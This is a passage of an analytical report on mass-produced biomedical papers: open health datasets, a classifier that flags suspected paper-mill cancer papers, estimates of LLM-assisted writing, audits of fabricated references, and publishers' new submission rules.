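Authors now name their datasets in titles more often. "NHANES" appeared in 22% of the titles of NHANES papers in 2022 and 43% in 2025. For CDC WONDER papers, the share naming the dataset rose from 7% to 53%, almost as much as the share using the word "trends". As a rough check, if every paper with the dataset's abbreviation in its title is excluded, the number of NHANES papers grew by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.4, FAERS papers by 3.4 instead of 5.6, and CDC WONDER papers by about 9 instead of 17. This check is strict because it excludes the kind of titles that a template produces. The number of remaining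 papers still grew faster than the number of genomics papers, though only slightly for NHANES.

A search could also pick up papers that mention a dataset without using it. Hsieh and colleagues checked a random sample of 162 of the TriNetX articles they found, and all of them had used TriNetX.

The totals depend heavily on the search, though. For NHANES papers from 2024, the PubMed search that Maupin and colleagues used for their study of copies found 5,182, while a simpler one by Suchak, Spick and colleagues found 7,876. The OpenAlex search found 1,309 US affiliations on TriNetX papers from 2025, but Web of Science had only 871 articles from all countries. Hsieh and colleagues left out meeting abstracts and some other kinds of publication, which probably accounts for part of the gap. Any of these searches can show a trend if it stays the same from year to year, but the 11,577 could be off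 by a thousand or more.

### Excess papers and bad papers

The number of papers above the forecast could be higher or lower than the number of mass-produced papers. UK Biobank's new data include measurements of proteins in the blood, and the word "plasma" now appears in 3.8% of the titles of UK Biobank papers, up from 0.3%. Many of those papers must be ordinary research on data that weren't available before. Papers within the forecast can also be formulaic, because people were already using the NHANES template before 2022. Spick and colleagues didn't review the papers individually, and they acknowledge that a rise can have legitimate causes.

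Mass production is a likely explanation because the growth, the more uniform titles and the change in geography mostly occurred in the same datasets. The evidence is very strong for CDC WONDER and FAERS, and weakest for UK Biobank, whose titles changed little.

In their blog post, Barnett and Spick gave a ratio of ten mass-manufactured papers to one legitimate paper. That would make 91% of the papers mass-produced, much higher than the excess of about 50% across the nine datasets.

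The two figures can both be right, because the post refers only to "some datasets" and the 50% is an average. If every paper in 2022 was legitimate, the number of legitimate papers hasn't changed, and all the others are mass-produced, then the ratio of mass-produced to legitimate papers is about 16 to one for CDC WONDER, 7 to one for TriNetX, between 4 and 5 to one for FAERS and FinnGen, and 1.4 to one for NHANES. On these assumptions, only CDC WONDER reaches ten to one. The post doesn't show the calculation behind its figure, so the 50% is safer to use, although it measures the excess of papers and not their quality.

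An excess of 11,577 papers is well under 1% of the nearly two million biomedical papers published in a year. This may be why Bekkerman and colleagues saw little sign of it in the literature as a whole. They measured how much papers differ in their terminology and found that biomedical papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, but most of that change disappeared when they removed 105 standard phrases about things like licensing and author contributions. A large number of near-identical papers using nine datasets could be a serious problem for anyone who studies, for example, depression in NHANES, but hardly affect an average over a million papers.

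### A quarter of a million cancer papers

The other large count is based on the wording of papers rather than their number. In *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (The BMJ, January 2026), Baptiste Scancar and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise titles and abstracts that resemble those of known paper-mill papers.

The researchers started with 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch's database lists as paper-mill work. They added 2,202 presumably genuine papers from sources where they expected few fakes. A third of these came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, another third from four leading journals such as *Cell*, and most of the rest were highly cited papers from Taiwan. Only 101 of the presumably genuine papers were from China, all from the same four journals. The researchers used 70% of the whole collection to train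 BERT, a fairly small language model that can sort texts into categories. The trained classifier scores each sentence separately and averages the scores.

On 551 papers it hadn't processed before, the classifier flagged 87% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 4% of the genuine papers. The team then tested it on about 6,200 others, half of them suspected fakes that image-integrity experts had identified. It flagged 87% of the suspected fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. It also flagged 72% of 873 papers in which earlier investigators had found wrong gene sequences or cell lines, although it had no information about those errors.

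The team's tool flagged 261,245 of 2.6 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, or 9.9%. The flagged share rose almost exponentially from around 1% in the early 2000s to a peak of over 16% in 2022, according to ecancer's *New tool exposes scale of fake research flooding cancer science* (2026). Even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor, the share was above 10% that year.

Some of the flags are false alarms. If 1,000 of 10,000 cancer papers came from mills, the classifier would flag about 870 of them and, at a false-alarm rate of 4%, about 360 of the 9,000 genuine papers. Roughly 30% of the flagged papers would be genuine. The true share of fake papers can also be estimated from the 9.9% that were flagged, as Sabel and colleagues did with their red flags. It is about 7.1%, or 187,000 papers, if the false-alarm rate is 4%, and 10.3%, or 273,000, if the rate is 1%.

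There is some support for the lower error rate. The classifier flagged only about 1% of papers from the early 2000s, so it can't have wrongly flagged 4% of them. But genuine papers may have become easier to mistake for fakes since then, because paper mills often write about microRNA and other fashionable topics in molecular biology that honest researchers also took up during those years.

### Is the classifier biased against Chinese authors?

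The classifier flagged 36% of the cancer papers from China, compared with 2% of those from the United States. Chinese mill papers made up much of the training data, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the writing style or topics of Chinese hospital researchers.

Scancar and colleagues think the classifier is unlikely to be biased against Chinese authors, because a biased classifier would not miss so many fakes from China. Of the fakes the classifier missed, 90% came from China, compared with 47% of all the papers in the validation sets.

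This comparison doesn't work because the 47% includes the genuine papers, which were half of the total and were deliberately chosen mostly from other countries. If 5% of the genuine papers were Chinese, then about 89% of the fakes must have been, so the classifier missed Chinese fakes about as often as it missed the others. The more important error is flagging genuine Chinese papers, but the team had very few of those to test, and nearly all of them probably came from elite journals or high-profile groups. The 36% might be close to the truth, since other investigations have also found many paper-mill products from Chinese hospitals, but this study can't confirm it.

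The team called for a larger, manually checked set of Chinese papers. They also stressed that a flag is a reason to examine a paper and does not establish fraud.

The flagged papers and the 11,577 are mostly different papers. The classifier flagged more than 10% of papers in cancer biology but under 2% in epidemiology, the field of most studies that use open health datasets. The low rate in epidemiology doesn't show that NHANES papers are sound, because the classifier was trained on a different kind of fake paper.

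### How much of the growth did AI cause?

The share of cancer papers flagged as suspicious peaked in 2022, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November that year, so paper mills could not have used it to produce the rise. They used templates and paid staff. The quarter of a million flagged cancer papers are therefore not evidence of AI's effect on medicine.

The share of flagged papers fell slightly in 2023 and 2024. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have caught more fakes, that PubMed may not have listed all the recent papers yet, or that paper mills may have changed their templates after generative AI arrived. If the templates changed, the number of fakes could have kept rising while the classifier, which was trained on older ones, flagged fewer of them.

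The timing of the growth in papers using open health datasets fits AI much better. The number of papers using NHANES, FinnGen and the Global Burden of Disease rose above its earlier trend in 2023. Papers using FAERS followed in 2024, and the largest acceleration for TriNetX and CDC WONDER came in 2025. LLMs became available to all researchers at about the same time, so they can't explain why growth came later for some datasets than others. Researchers seem to have discovered one dataset after another and kept using the earlier ones.

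For most datasets, the number of papers didn't grow unusually fast, although an LLM can write code for them just as easily. CHARLS resembles the US Health and Retirement Study and the European survey SHARE, which also follow older people over many years and are open to outside researchers who register. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of papers using CHARLS nearly tripled, while the number using each of the other two stayed about the same. The difference must come from something other than AI, probably from who needs papers and which templates they know.

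AI might also help ordinary researchers write more. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) compared authors' output before and after their first abstract with signs of LLM use. On bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, output rose by 53% relative to similar authors without such signs. For authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, it rose by 89%.

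These figures are probably too high. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026) showed in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* that the method can find a rise where there is none. For example, a researcher might post one paper a month on average, and a detector might flag 30% of papers at random. The month before the first flagged paper has no flagged papers, so it averages only 0.7 papers, while later months average one. Output therefore seems to rise by 43%, although the researcher's habits haven't changed.

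They then repeated the original analysis on arXiv papers and found a rise of about 43%. When they replaced the LLM detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", the rise was about 45%.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) replied in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accepting that the flaw is real but arguing that it explains only part of the rise. To avoid it, they identified LLM users from papers posted in 2023, then compared output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022. Output was 17% to 25% higher, depending on how strict the detector was. They found no rise when they ran the same test on data from before ChatGPT. A more cautious comparison gave an increase of about 7%. They don't claim that LLMs caused any of these increases, since people who are about to write more may also be more likely to try new tools. They give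 no separate new figure for biology.

Even the higher of these numbers is too small to explain the excess. If LLMs had raised the output of everyone who uses the nine datasets by 25%, the forecast for 2025 would rise from 11,400 to about 14,300, and that increase would cover a quarter of the excess. The original 53% would cover about half. The rest would have to come from people or mills that weren't publishing on these datasets before.

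Help with English from LLMs doesn't explain the eightfold rise in Chinese papers on American side-effect reports, though it should have benefited honest Chinese researchers more than American ones. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) estimated that the share of AI-generated sentences rose by 6.6 percentage points after ChatGPT in papers whose first author worked in a non-English-speaking country, and by 4.6 points elsewhere. This help would have raised Chinese output across biomedicine, but Bekkerman and colleagues found that Asia's output in health and life sciences in 2024 was roughly where the trend before the slowdown would have put it.

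LLMs probably made the growth in these datasets much larger, because they removed most of the work of producing a kind of paper that many people already wanted. The size of this effect is unknown, and Spick and colleagues didn't test the text of the 23,005 papers for signs of AI.

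## How the use of AI is measured in published papers

Other researchers have looked for signs of AI in the text of all kinds of biomedical papers, not only formulaic ones. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, estimated that 89% of papers from December 2025 had help from an LLM. A preprint from January 2026 found AI-generated text in only about one in eight papers from 2025. Both could be roughly right, because the first figure is for papers that had help from an LLM and the second is for papers that contain AI-generated text.

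### Counting words

LLMs overuse certain words. In PubMed Central, a free archive of full papers, the share of papers containing a form of "underscore" rose from about 3% in 2022 to nearly 30% in 2025, according to Kousha and Thelwall's *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025).

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, searched 15 million PubMed abstracts for words used more often than expected. They projected each word's 2024 frequency from its frequency in 2021 and 2022, then compared the projection with the actual figure. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected. "Potential" was already common, but the share of abstracts containing it was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

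Events also change the vocabulary of medicine. During the pandemic, nearly all the words that surged, such as "lockdown" and "remdesivir", were about the subject matter. In 2024, by contrast, nearly all of them were stylistic, and most were verbs. A new disease or treatment can't explain why authors in so many fields began to write "crucial" more often.

An example with invented frequencies shows how a shift like this becomes an estimate. Suppose 20% of papers contained a certain word before ChatGPT, and the trend suggests that 20% would still contain it today, but 44% do. Out of 1,000 papers, 440 contain the word instead of the expected 200, so LLMs must have added it to at least 240, or 24%.

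That minimum is too low, because some people who used an LLM would have written the word anyway. A better calculation starts with the 560 papers that don't contain it. People who write without an LLM leave the word out 80% of the time, so there can be at most 560 / 0.8 = 700 papers by such people. The other 300, or 30%, must have had help. As a formula:

minimum share = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.44 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.30

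The true share is 30% only if every paper written with an LLM contains the word. If 60% of them do, the true share is (0.44 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 60%.

This method can't show who used an LLM. Even if the true share is 30%, 140 of the 440 papers containing the word were written without AI, so an editor who treated the word as proof of AI use would be wrong about nearly a third of them.

### Why 13.5% became 31%

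Kobak and colleagues reported in 2025 that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. They used the simpler calculation, which gave 24% in the example, but applied it to groups of words, counting an abstract if it contained at least one word from the group. The 13.5% figure is the average of the results for a group of 291 fairly rare words (13.6%) and a group of ten common ones (13.4%).

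Two members of that team, Kobak and González-Márquez, also worked on the 2026 study, which used the second formula with groups of words so common that nearly every text an LLM has worked on should contain at least one. The minimum should therefore be close to the true share, so Holzwarth and colleagues treat it as an estimate. Their estimate for abstracts from 2024 is 31%.

The simpler calculation works badly with such common words. If 80% of abstracts would contain at least one of them without LLMs, the increase can't be more than 20 percentage points, even if every author uses an LLM. The two studies also covered somewhat different papers, the first PubMed abstracts in general and the second only open-access papers with the usual four sections (introduction, methods, results and discussion).

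Authors have more places to use an LLM in a full paper than in an abstract. The estimates of LLM use in full papers are 52% for 2024, 77% for 2025 and 89% for December 2025.

### Differences by section and country

Longer sections are more likely to include some AI-assisted text, so the team also estimated LLM use in random passages of 255 words. The table gives both estimates for December 2025.

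| Part of the paper | Whole part | Random 255-word passage |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper without abstract | 89% | 40% |

In the last row, 89% of papers had AI help somewhere, but only about four in ten passages did. A paper counts towards the 89% even if its authors used an LLM for only a few paragraphs of the discussion. Kobak was more concerned about the results sections, because LLMs can invent data, according to 王.

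The estimates for 2025 also vary by the country of the first author. They are highest for South Korea (85%), China (82%) and Taiwan (80%), compared with 39% for the United States and 28% for the United Kingdom. The combined rate was 37% for countries where most people speak English as their first language and 72% for all others. Translation and language editing probably explain the difference.

The real gap may be smaller. Kobak and colleagues pointed out that native speakers might use LLMs just as often but be better at noticing and deleting the unnatural words. The British figure is also imprecise because 91% of British papers already contained at least one of the words used for this comparison in 2022, leaving little room for an increase.

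### How reliable is the 89%?

Kobak told 王 that he at first suspected a calculation error. The team tested the method on simulated papers for which they knew the true share of LLM use, and the estimates were always within two percentage points of it. But in the simulation, people who wrote without an LLM never changed their vocabulary. Real authors might, and the test didn't measure how much that would affect the estimates.

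Estimates of AI use could be much too high if people have picked up some of the words used to detect it from reading AI text. The comparison of countries used a fixed list of 251 words, which gives an overall estimate of 68% for 2025 instead of 77%. About 95% of that year's papers contained at least one of the words, and the estimate implies that about 84% would have done so without LLMs. If the true figure were 90% rather than 84%, because people now use these words more in their own writing, the estimate would drop from 68% to 50%.

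Estimates of AI use can also be too low if people avoid the words typical of AI. Pesquisa FAPESP's *The extent to which artificial intelligence is used in biomedical research articles* (2025) describes a study in which some of these words, such as "advancement", became less common in late 2024, possibly because authors had told LLMs not to use them. Nobody knows whether this effect is larger than that of people adopting AI words in their own writing, though Holzwarth and colleagues expect changes in people's own vocabulary to be slower and smaller than the effect of direct editing by LLMs.

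Surveys offer some independent support. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, over 70% of respondents said they used LLMs for help with writing, and some others probably did but didn't admit it. The 89% figure is uncertain, but it seems very likely that most biomedical papers now have some AI help.

### The one-in-eight estimate

The lower figure comes from *Fine-Grained Detection of AI-Generated Writing in the Biomedical Literature*, by Richard She of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. The study used Pangram's detector, which scores each passage of a few hundred words for how likely it is that AI wrote it. It covered papers from 13 well-known journals, excluding their methods sections. Pangram flagged at least one passage in 12.4% of the papers from 2025.

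In She's tests, Pangram flagged none of 1,000 papers from 2021. She then removed the abstract, introduction or discussion from ten of those papers and asked four LLMs to write replacements. Pangram classified every replacement by three of the models as fully AI-generated. The fourth model was a version of ChatGPT released only that November, and Pangram classified seven of its ten abstracts, eight of its ten introductions and nine of its ten discussions as fully AI-generated. A detector may therefore miss more text each time a new model appears.

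These tests used sections that an LLM had written in full, so they show little about text that a person wrote and an LLM corrected. Pangram probably misses much of that corrected text. It found almost no AI text in papers from 2022 to 2024, but word counts by Kobak and colleagues suggest that LLMs had processed at least 7% of the 2024 abstracts in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and similar journals.

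The 13 journals in She's sample are also unusual. Most specialise in molecular or cell biology, and they don't include *Scientific Reports* or the Frontiers journals that published so many of the NHANES papers. ScienceAlert (2026) reported the result as around one in eight papers "in biomedical science", a generalisation the sample can't support.

AI text was concentrated in certain laboratories. Six of 5,077 papers appeared to be entirely AI-generated, and none disclosed it. The AI detector Pangram classified only two of 18 other 2025 papers by the same senior authors as fully human-written.

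Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, got a similar figure with a different detector, Originality.AI. They ran it on 7,251 articles from *JAMA Network Open* and counted those that probably contained more than 10% AI text. The monthly share rose from zero in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025.

| Study | Text examined | What counts | Result |
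|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | PubMed abstracts, 2024 | Increase in typical AI words | At least 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Open-access full papers, 2025 | Any AI help that changes the vocabulary | 77% |
| She | 13 journals, 2025, without methods | At least one passage that seems AI-written | 12.4% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | *JAMA Network Open*, March 2025 | Probably more than 10% AI text | 11.3% |

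### Judging a single paper

Unlike a word count, a detector classifies individual papers, but it can be wrong. In some months before ChatGPT existed, Originality.AI flagged up to 2.2% of the *JAMA Network Open* articles, presumably by mistake. It flagged only six of the 15 articles whose authors disclosed using an LLM to help with the writing, although some of those authors may have used it very little.

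Even when detection software correctly identifies AI use, the result may reveal little about who did the thinking. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses an experiment with letters that people had written themselves. Detection software classified 97% to 100% of the originals as human. After ChatGPT had polished them, it flagged 75% to 85% as AI-generated, though usually without high confidence. Such results could easily lead to accusations against an honest author who needs help with English.

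Human readers can do even worse. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, raters correctly identified only five of 30 texts people wrote without AI, mistaking 13 for AI text and 12 for a mixture of human and AI writing. But reviewers' performance ranged from near-total failure to reasonable accuracy across earlier experiments cited in *Confidence without consensus?*, a study of urology abstracts.

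### References that don't exist

LLMs sometimes invent references, and anyone can check whether a reference exists. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in *The Lancet* that looked for fabricated references. They collected 2,471,758 open-access papers published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The papers had 125.6 million references, and the team checked the 97.1 million that included a PubMed identifier, a number that should lead to the cited paper's record.

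CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes how the review detected fake references. Software compared the title in each reference with the title in the PubMed or Crossref record. If they didn't match, it filtered out likely false alarms and then searched four databases for the cited title. A reference to a real publication with the wrong identifier counted as an ordinary error, while a title that didn't appear in any of the databases counted as fabricated.

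The software flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. Its precision was 91%, so roughly 360 of these are probably false alarms. The team didn't estimate how many fabricated references the software missed.

The number of affected papers and the number of fabricated references are easy to confuse, because news reports give both as rates per paper:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Same share, per 10,000 papers | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
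|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 22 | 51.3 (last quarter only) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36 | 56.9 |

In early 2026, about 36 in every 10,000 papers contained fabricated references, with a total of 57 between them. Most of the 2,810 papers with fabricated references had one or two, but 246 had three or more. In the worst example, a paper on a surgical technique, 18 of the 30 references the team checked were fabricated.

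Reviews had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Reviews usually have longer reference lists, as Topaz noted in an interview with China's *National Business Daily*, so the higher rate may not mean that their authors are more careless. But Topaz also said that authors are especially likely to use AI to gather and summarise literature, the task that most easily produces fake references.

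At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fake citations, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). That leaves about 45 papers that publishers had acted on.

### Why the audit probably missed most of them

The audit left out 28.5 million references that had no PubMed identifier. Many fabricated references are probably among those, because a publication that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own. The audit could find a fabricated reference only if it came with another paper's identifier.

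Other counts are much higher. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 19 million references, including those without identifiers, from a random tenth of recent PubMed Central papers. Some real references are always hard to find, so the team subtracted the share that couldn't be found before LLMs. By August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references, or about 8,140 across PubMed Central that month, twice as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. The method gives only a total and can't identify which references are fake.

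For *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), the company Grounded AI ran its software on more than 4,000 publications from 2025, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found at least one invalid reference in 65 of these, or about one in 62 of the whole sample. The sample included books and fields other than medicine, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the audit's one in 458.

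This evidence doesn't prove that LLMs caused every fake reference. Topaz's team couldn't determine the cause and suggested that paper mills and changes in indexing might have contributed. But the sharp rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with LLMs would have first come out in large numbers. Zhao and colleagues also found that arXiv papers with more signs of AI writing had more references they couldn't trace.

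Most of the fake references seem to be spread across many papers rather than concentrated in a few fraudulent ones. In PubMed Central, the share of papers with a few untraceable references, up to a tenth of the list, rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share with at least half untraceable rose by only 0.018 points. This is what one would expect if many ordinary authors accept an LLM's suggestions without checking them all.

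Careful people can also miss a fake reference. Topaz started the project after using an AI tool to polish a commentary. Topaz knew that such tools invent references and had checked them all, but a journal editor still found one that didn't exist.

### What these measures say about quality

AI text is now weak evidence that a paper is bad. If 77% of papers in 2025 had AI help, such help could be at most 1.3 times as common among bad papers as among papers in general. Much of the help is also harmless. In a *Nature* survey of 5,229 researchers that Holzwarth and colleagues cite, 28% had used AI to edit a paper, but only 8% had used it to write a first draft.

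AI words may have been a better warning of a bad paper when fewer people used LLMs. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, points to a finding that these words were more common in papers that journals later retracted. But investigators may have noticed some of those papers because of their wording, so the finding doesn't show that they were worse than other papers with AI text.

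Good prose is no longer a strong sign of quality. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* cites a test in which abstracts written by ChatGPT were more readable than the originals but worse overall.

A fabricated reference is better evidence of a problem, because it shows that no author looked up the source and no reviewer or editor noticed. How much this matters depends on what the reference was for. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called the *Lancet* audit "simplistic" because it didn't separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from incidental ones, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). One fake among 60 references in an introduction suggests haste, but a fake in a review is more serious because the cited studies are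 the review's evidence.

Newer AI systems may produce fewer fake references. Many can search the web, and ScienceAlert points out that current AI can check whether every reference in a list exists. But *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), which tested ten LLMs on nearly 70,000 citations, found that improvement depended on which company made the model. The number of fake references in published papers was still rising in early 2026, but biomedical papers typically take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so papers published then reflect the tools of mid-2025.

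If the numbers do fall, it won't necessarily mean authors have become more careful. An AI agent that checks its own references can produce a worthless NHANES paper in which every cited study is real. Hosseini considers inaccurate or biased AI citations a bigger problem than invented ones. For example, an LLM might cite a real study for something the study never found, and someone would have to read the study, not just look up its title, to notice the mistake.

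## How journals, publishers and data holders have responded

Editors can't reliably tell whether AI wrote a manuscript, so the publishers that have acted most firmly against formulaic papers have made rules about the data instead. The main rules came in over about 14 months:

| Date | Journals | Studies affected | What authors need |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Frontiers | Mendelian randomization | New experiments or their own data |
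| May 2025 | Frontiers | Simple queries of public data, including NHANES | New experiments or their own data |
| July 2025 | *Journal of Global Health* | Analyses of large open datasets | Five declarations |
| July 2025 | *Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* | Analyses of side-effect reports | An invitation from the editors |
| September 2025 | PLOS | Public health and social science databases | An acceptable research question and recent enough data (by December, also validating work) |

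### Studies that use only public data

After a sudden rise in Mendelian randomization submissions in 2024, Frontiers began in July of that year to reject such studies without review unless the authors added something new. In May 2025 it extended the rule to NHANES papers and all others "based on simple queries of public data". *Cutting through fast-churn science* (2025), an article on the publisher's website, gives the requirement as "new experimental validation or additional data from their own institution". According to 康, Elena Vicario, Frontiers' head of research integrity, described it in much the same way in September 2026 and said that it also covers purely bioinformatic studies.

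PLOS, the non-profit publisher of *PLOS One* and *PLOS Medicine*, announced on its blog in September 2025 that studies using public databases would have to meet common standards on "the research question and the age of the dataset", but it didn't say how old the data could be. Three months later, Cunha, de Bruijn and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Setting the standard for high-quality studies using open health datasets* that PLOS journals would automatically reject such studies unless the authors added work such as "experiments or primary analyses that validate results".

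Frontiers and PLOS may disagree about what counts as validation. Frontiers wants data that are new or the authors' own. Cunha and colleagues, all PLOS editors, advise authors to repeat a finding in several datasets, so a second public survey might be enough.

Honest validation would remove most chance findings. In the earlier example of selective reporting, researchers ended up with 421 significant findings, 86 of them true and 335 false. If they retested all 421 on new patients, with an 80% chance of detecting each real link, about 69 true findings and 17 false ones would pass. The share of true findings would rise from 20% to 80%. Confounded links would often pass too, because the same third factor may well be present in the new patients.

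Confirming a weak link can take thousands of patients. In the NHANES atlas, a single exposure typically explained an extra 0.14% of the variation in a trait. A hospital would need about 5,600 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a link that weak, and with 300 patients the chance is about 10%. An honest doctor will therefore usually fail to confirm a true but weak finding, while a less honest one can keep changing which patients are included until the new result agrees with the old one.

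The rule may also lead paper mills to return to inventing data. Records from the authors' own hospital are usually private, so outsiders can't check them as they can check an NHANES result.

Researchers without a hospital or laboratory are the most likely to be stopped unfairly. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* (Rudan, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes open datasets as an unprecedented opportunity for young researchers in low- and middle-income countries, who can do independent work without paying for fieldwork. Many of them have no data of their own to add, whereas doctors at large hospitals who want a paper for promotion often do.

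### Has the rule reduced submissions?

Submissions of Mendelian randomization studies to Frontiers fell by 61% in the first month and by more than 70% by September 2025. By then, the publisher had rejected 5,513 of these studies.

Authors who use NHANES data have been more persistent. Frontiers rejected 1,382 of their manuscripts in roughly the first four months of the new rule. According to 康, over 3,000 of the 12,000 or more public-data manuscripts Frontiers rejected in a year used NHANES, an average of at least 250 a month. By Mainous's count, Frontiers received 286 NHANES manuscripts in November 2024, before the rule. Authors therefore seem to be submitting them nearly as often as before, even though the rule has been public since 2025.

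*Frontiers in Pharmacology* published more than 120 studies of FAERS, the US database of side-effect reports, in 2024. After changing its guidelines in 2025, it had published only nine more by that September, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025). It had rejected 739 such studies since July 2024.

Authors can send a rejected manuscript to another publisher, so rejections at one publisher don't show that people are writing fewer of these papers. In *More science friction for less science fiction*, Byrne and Stender (2025) expect authors and paper mills to move to other datasets once they have exhausted the current one. Publication counts for 2025 can't show whether people are writing fewer of these papers, because many of that year's papers were submitted before the rules changed.

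### A journal that stopped taking drug-safety studies

*Expert Opinion on Drug Safety* went further than Frontiers or PLOS. In late July 2025 its publisher, Taylor & Francis, and its editor-in-chief decided to consider studies that search FAERS for drug-safety signals only by invitation. The journal had published 174 such studies in 2024, nearly 60% of everything it published that year. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that the journal had a rejection rate of over 80%. If that rate applied to these studies throughout 2024, the journal must have received nearly 900 of them. It struggled to cope even with extra staff or money for checking manuscripts before review.

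An invitation-only rule saves reviewers a lot of work, but it will also stop some useful research. Charles Khouri, a pharmacologist in Grenoble who has studied the surge, estimates that 60% to 70% of the label changes made after a drug goes on sale may come from databases like FAERS. His example is the diabetes drug pioglitazone. An analysis of side-effect reports suggested that it carried a risk of bladder cancer, later studies supported the finding, and the label changed. The rule also favours researchers the editors already know.

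The article named Wei Liu of Zhengzhou University as a co-author of several of the journal's FAERS papers. In a comment below the article, Liu objected to the ban and said stricter peer review would be preferable. Reviewers could ask whether a study has a clear question, whether the side effect is already on the label, and whether enough reports support the signal. Liu also rejected the idea that the team was mass-producing papers, saying that its seven FAERS papers in four years were the work of seven graduate students.

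These tests are sensible, but they need competent reviewers to apply them. Another commenter, a specialist in serotonin toxicity (a dangerous reaction to certain drugs), replied that there are far too few for the number of submissions. The specialist had warned editors about spurious findings some five years earlier, and most of those editors published the papers anyway. A ban seems defensible at a journal where one kind of study had filled most of the pages, especially since regulators and drug companies can still analyse the reports themselves. A ban at every drug-safety journal would be much harder to defend.

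### What authors must declare

The *Journal of Global Health* still accepts studies of open datasets but asks their authors for more information. Such manuscripts made up 10% of its submissions in 2023, 15% in 2024 and nearly 20% by July 2025, according to Igor Rudan, one of its editors-in-chief. That month it began to require authors to declare:

- all papers based on large data repositories that each co-author published in the previous three years
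- what makes the study original
- every other paper on a similar question in the same dataset, and where the manuscript cites it
- how they dealt with multiple testing
- how much they used AI chatbots, and for which parts of the paper

Authors fill in a table and add a short section on it between the introduction and the methods. The journal also treats a paper that merely rearranges published Global Burden of Disease estimates as a duplicate publication and won't consider it.

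The third declaration would be awkward to complete for the hypothetical seventh paper on oxidative balance and kidney disease, because the authors would have to list the other six and explain what theirs adds. But the declaration can't reveal copies still under review elsewhere.

The other answers are easier to get around. A doctor who buys a single paper from a mill has a short publication list that raises no suspicion. Someone who ran 200 tests can report only one and declare that there was nothing to correct for. Rudan and colleagues acknowledge that the system works only if authors are honest. In late 2023 the journal had already started asking all authors to declare that their paper did not come from a paper mill, but a mill's customer can presumably lie about that.

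Declarations do little harm to honest authors, taking perhaps an hour of their time. Rudan and colleagues also warn editors against suspecting a manuscript because it comes from a poorer country, even though many known paper mills operate where research is loosely regulated.

As another deterrent, Ide and Nakayama suggest requiring authors to post a preprint when they submit, as the journal *eLife* once did. Their names would stay publicly attached to a bad paper even if the journal rejected it. But preprint servers have the same problem as journals. In October 2025, the general server OSF Preprints announced that it would suspend operations indefinitely, partly because of AI-generated content and paper mills.

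### Automated screening

Frontiers uses an AI tool called AIRA to run more than 40 checks on each manuscript within seconds of its arrival, looking for plagiarism and other problems, according to *Research integrity*, a page on the publisher's website. One check looks for signs of a paper mill, using more than ten kinds of information about the manuscript, and passes anything suspicious to a team of over 60 specialists. The team stops around 45% of all manuscripts before peer review. That figure covers every subject and many reasons for rejection, so it isn't an estimate of how many manuscripts are formulaic or fraudulent.

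In 2025 Frontiers added two outside paper-mill detectors, the trade news site Knowledgespeak reported. One is the Papermill Alarm from Adam Day's company, Clear Skies, according to Research Information's *Frontiers broadens AI‑driven integrity checks with dual integration*. Frontiers wants its staff to look for several signs that agree before acting, which should protect some honest authors whose papers show only one.

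This kind of screening is best at finding connections. If a mill sends five versions of one manuscript to five Frontiers journals under different names, software can match them, while each editor would see only one. Screening is much less effective against someone outside any network who uses a chatbot and submits a single paper. Publishers also can't normally see what their competitors have received. Frontiers says it shares information about suspicious activity with other publishers, and Byrne and Stender recommend that journals warn one another about spikes in repetitive submissions.

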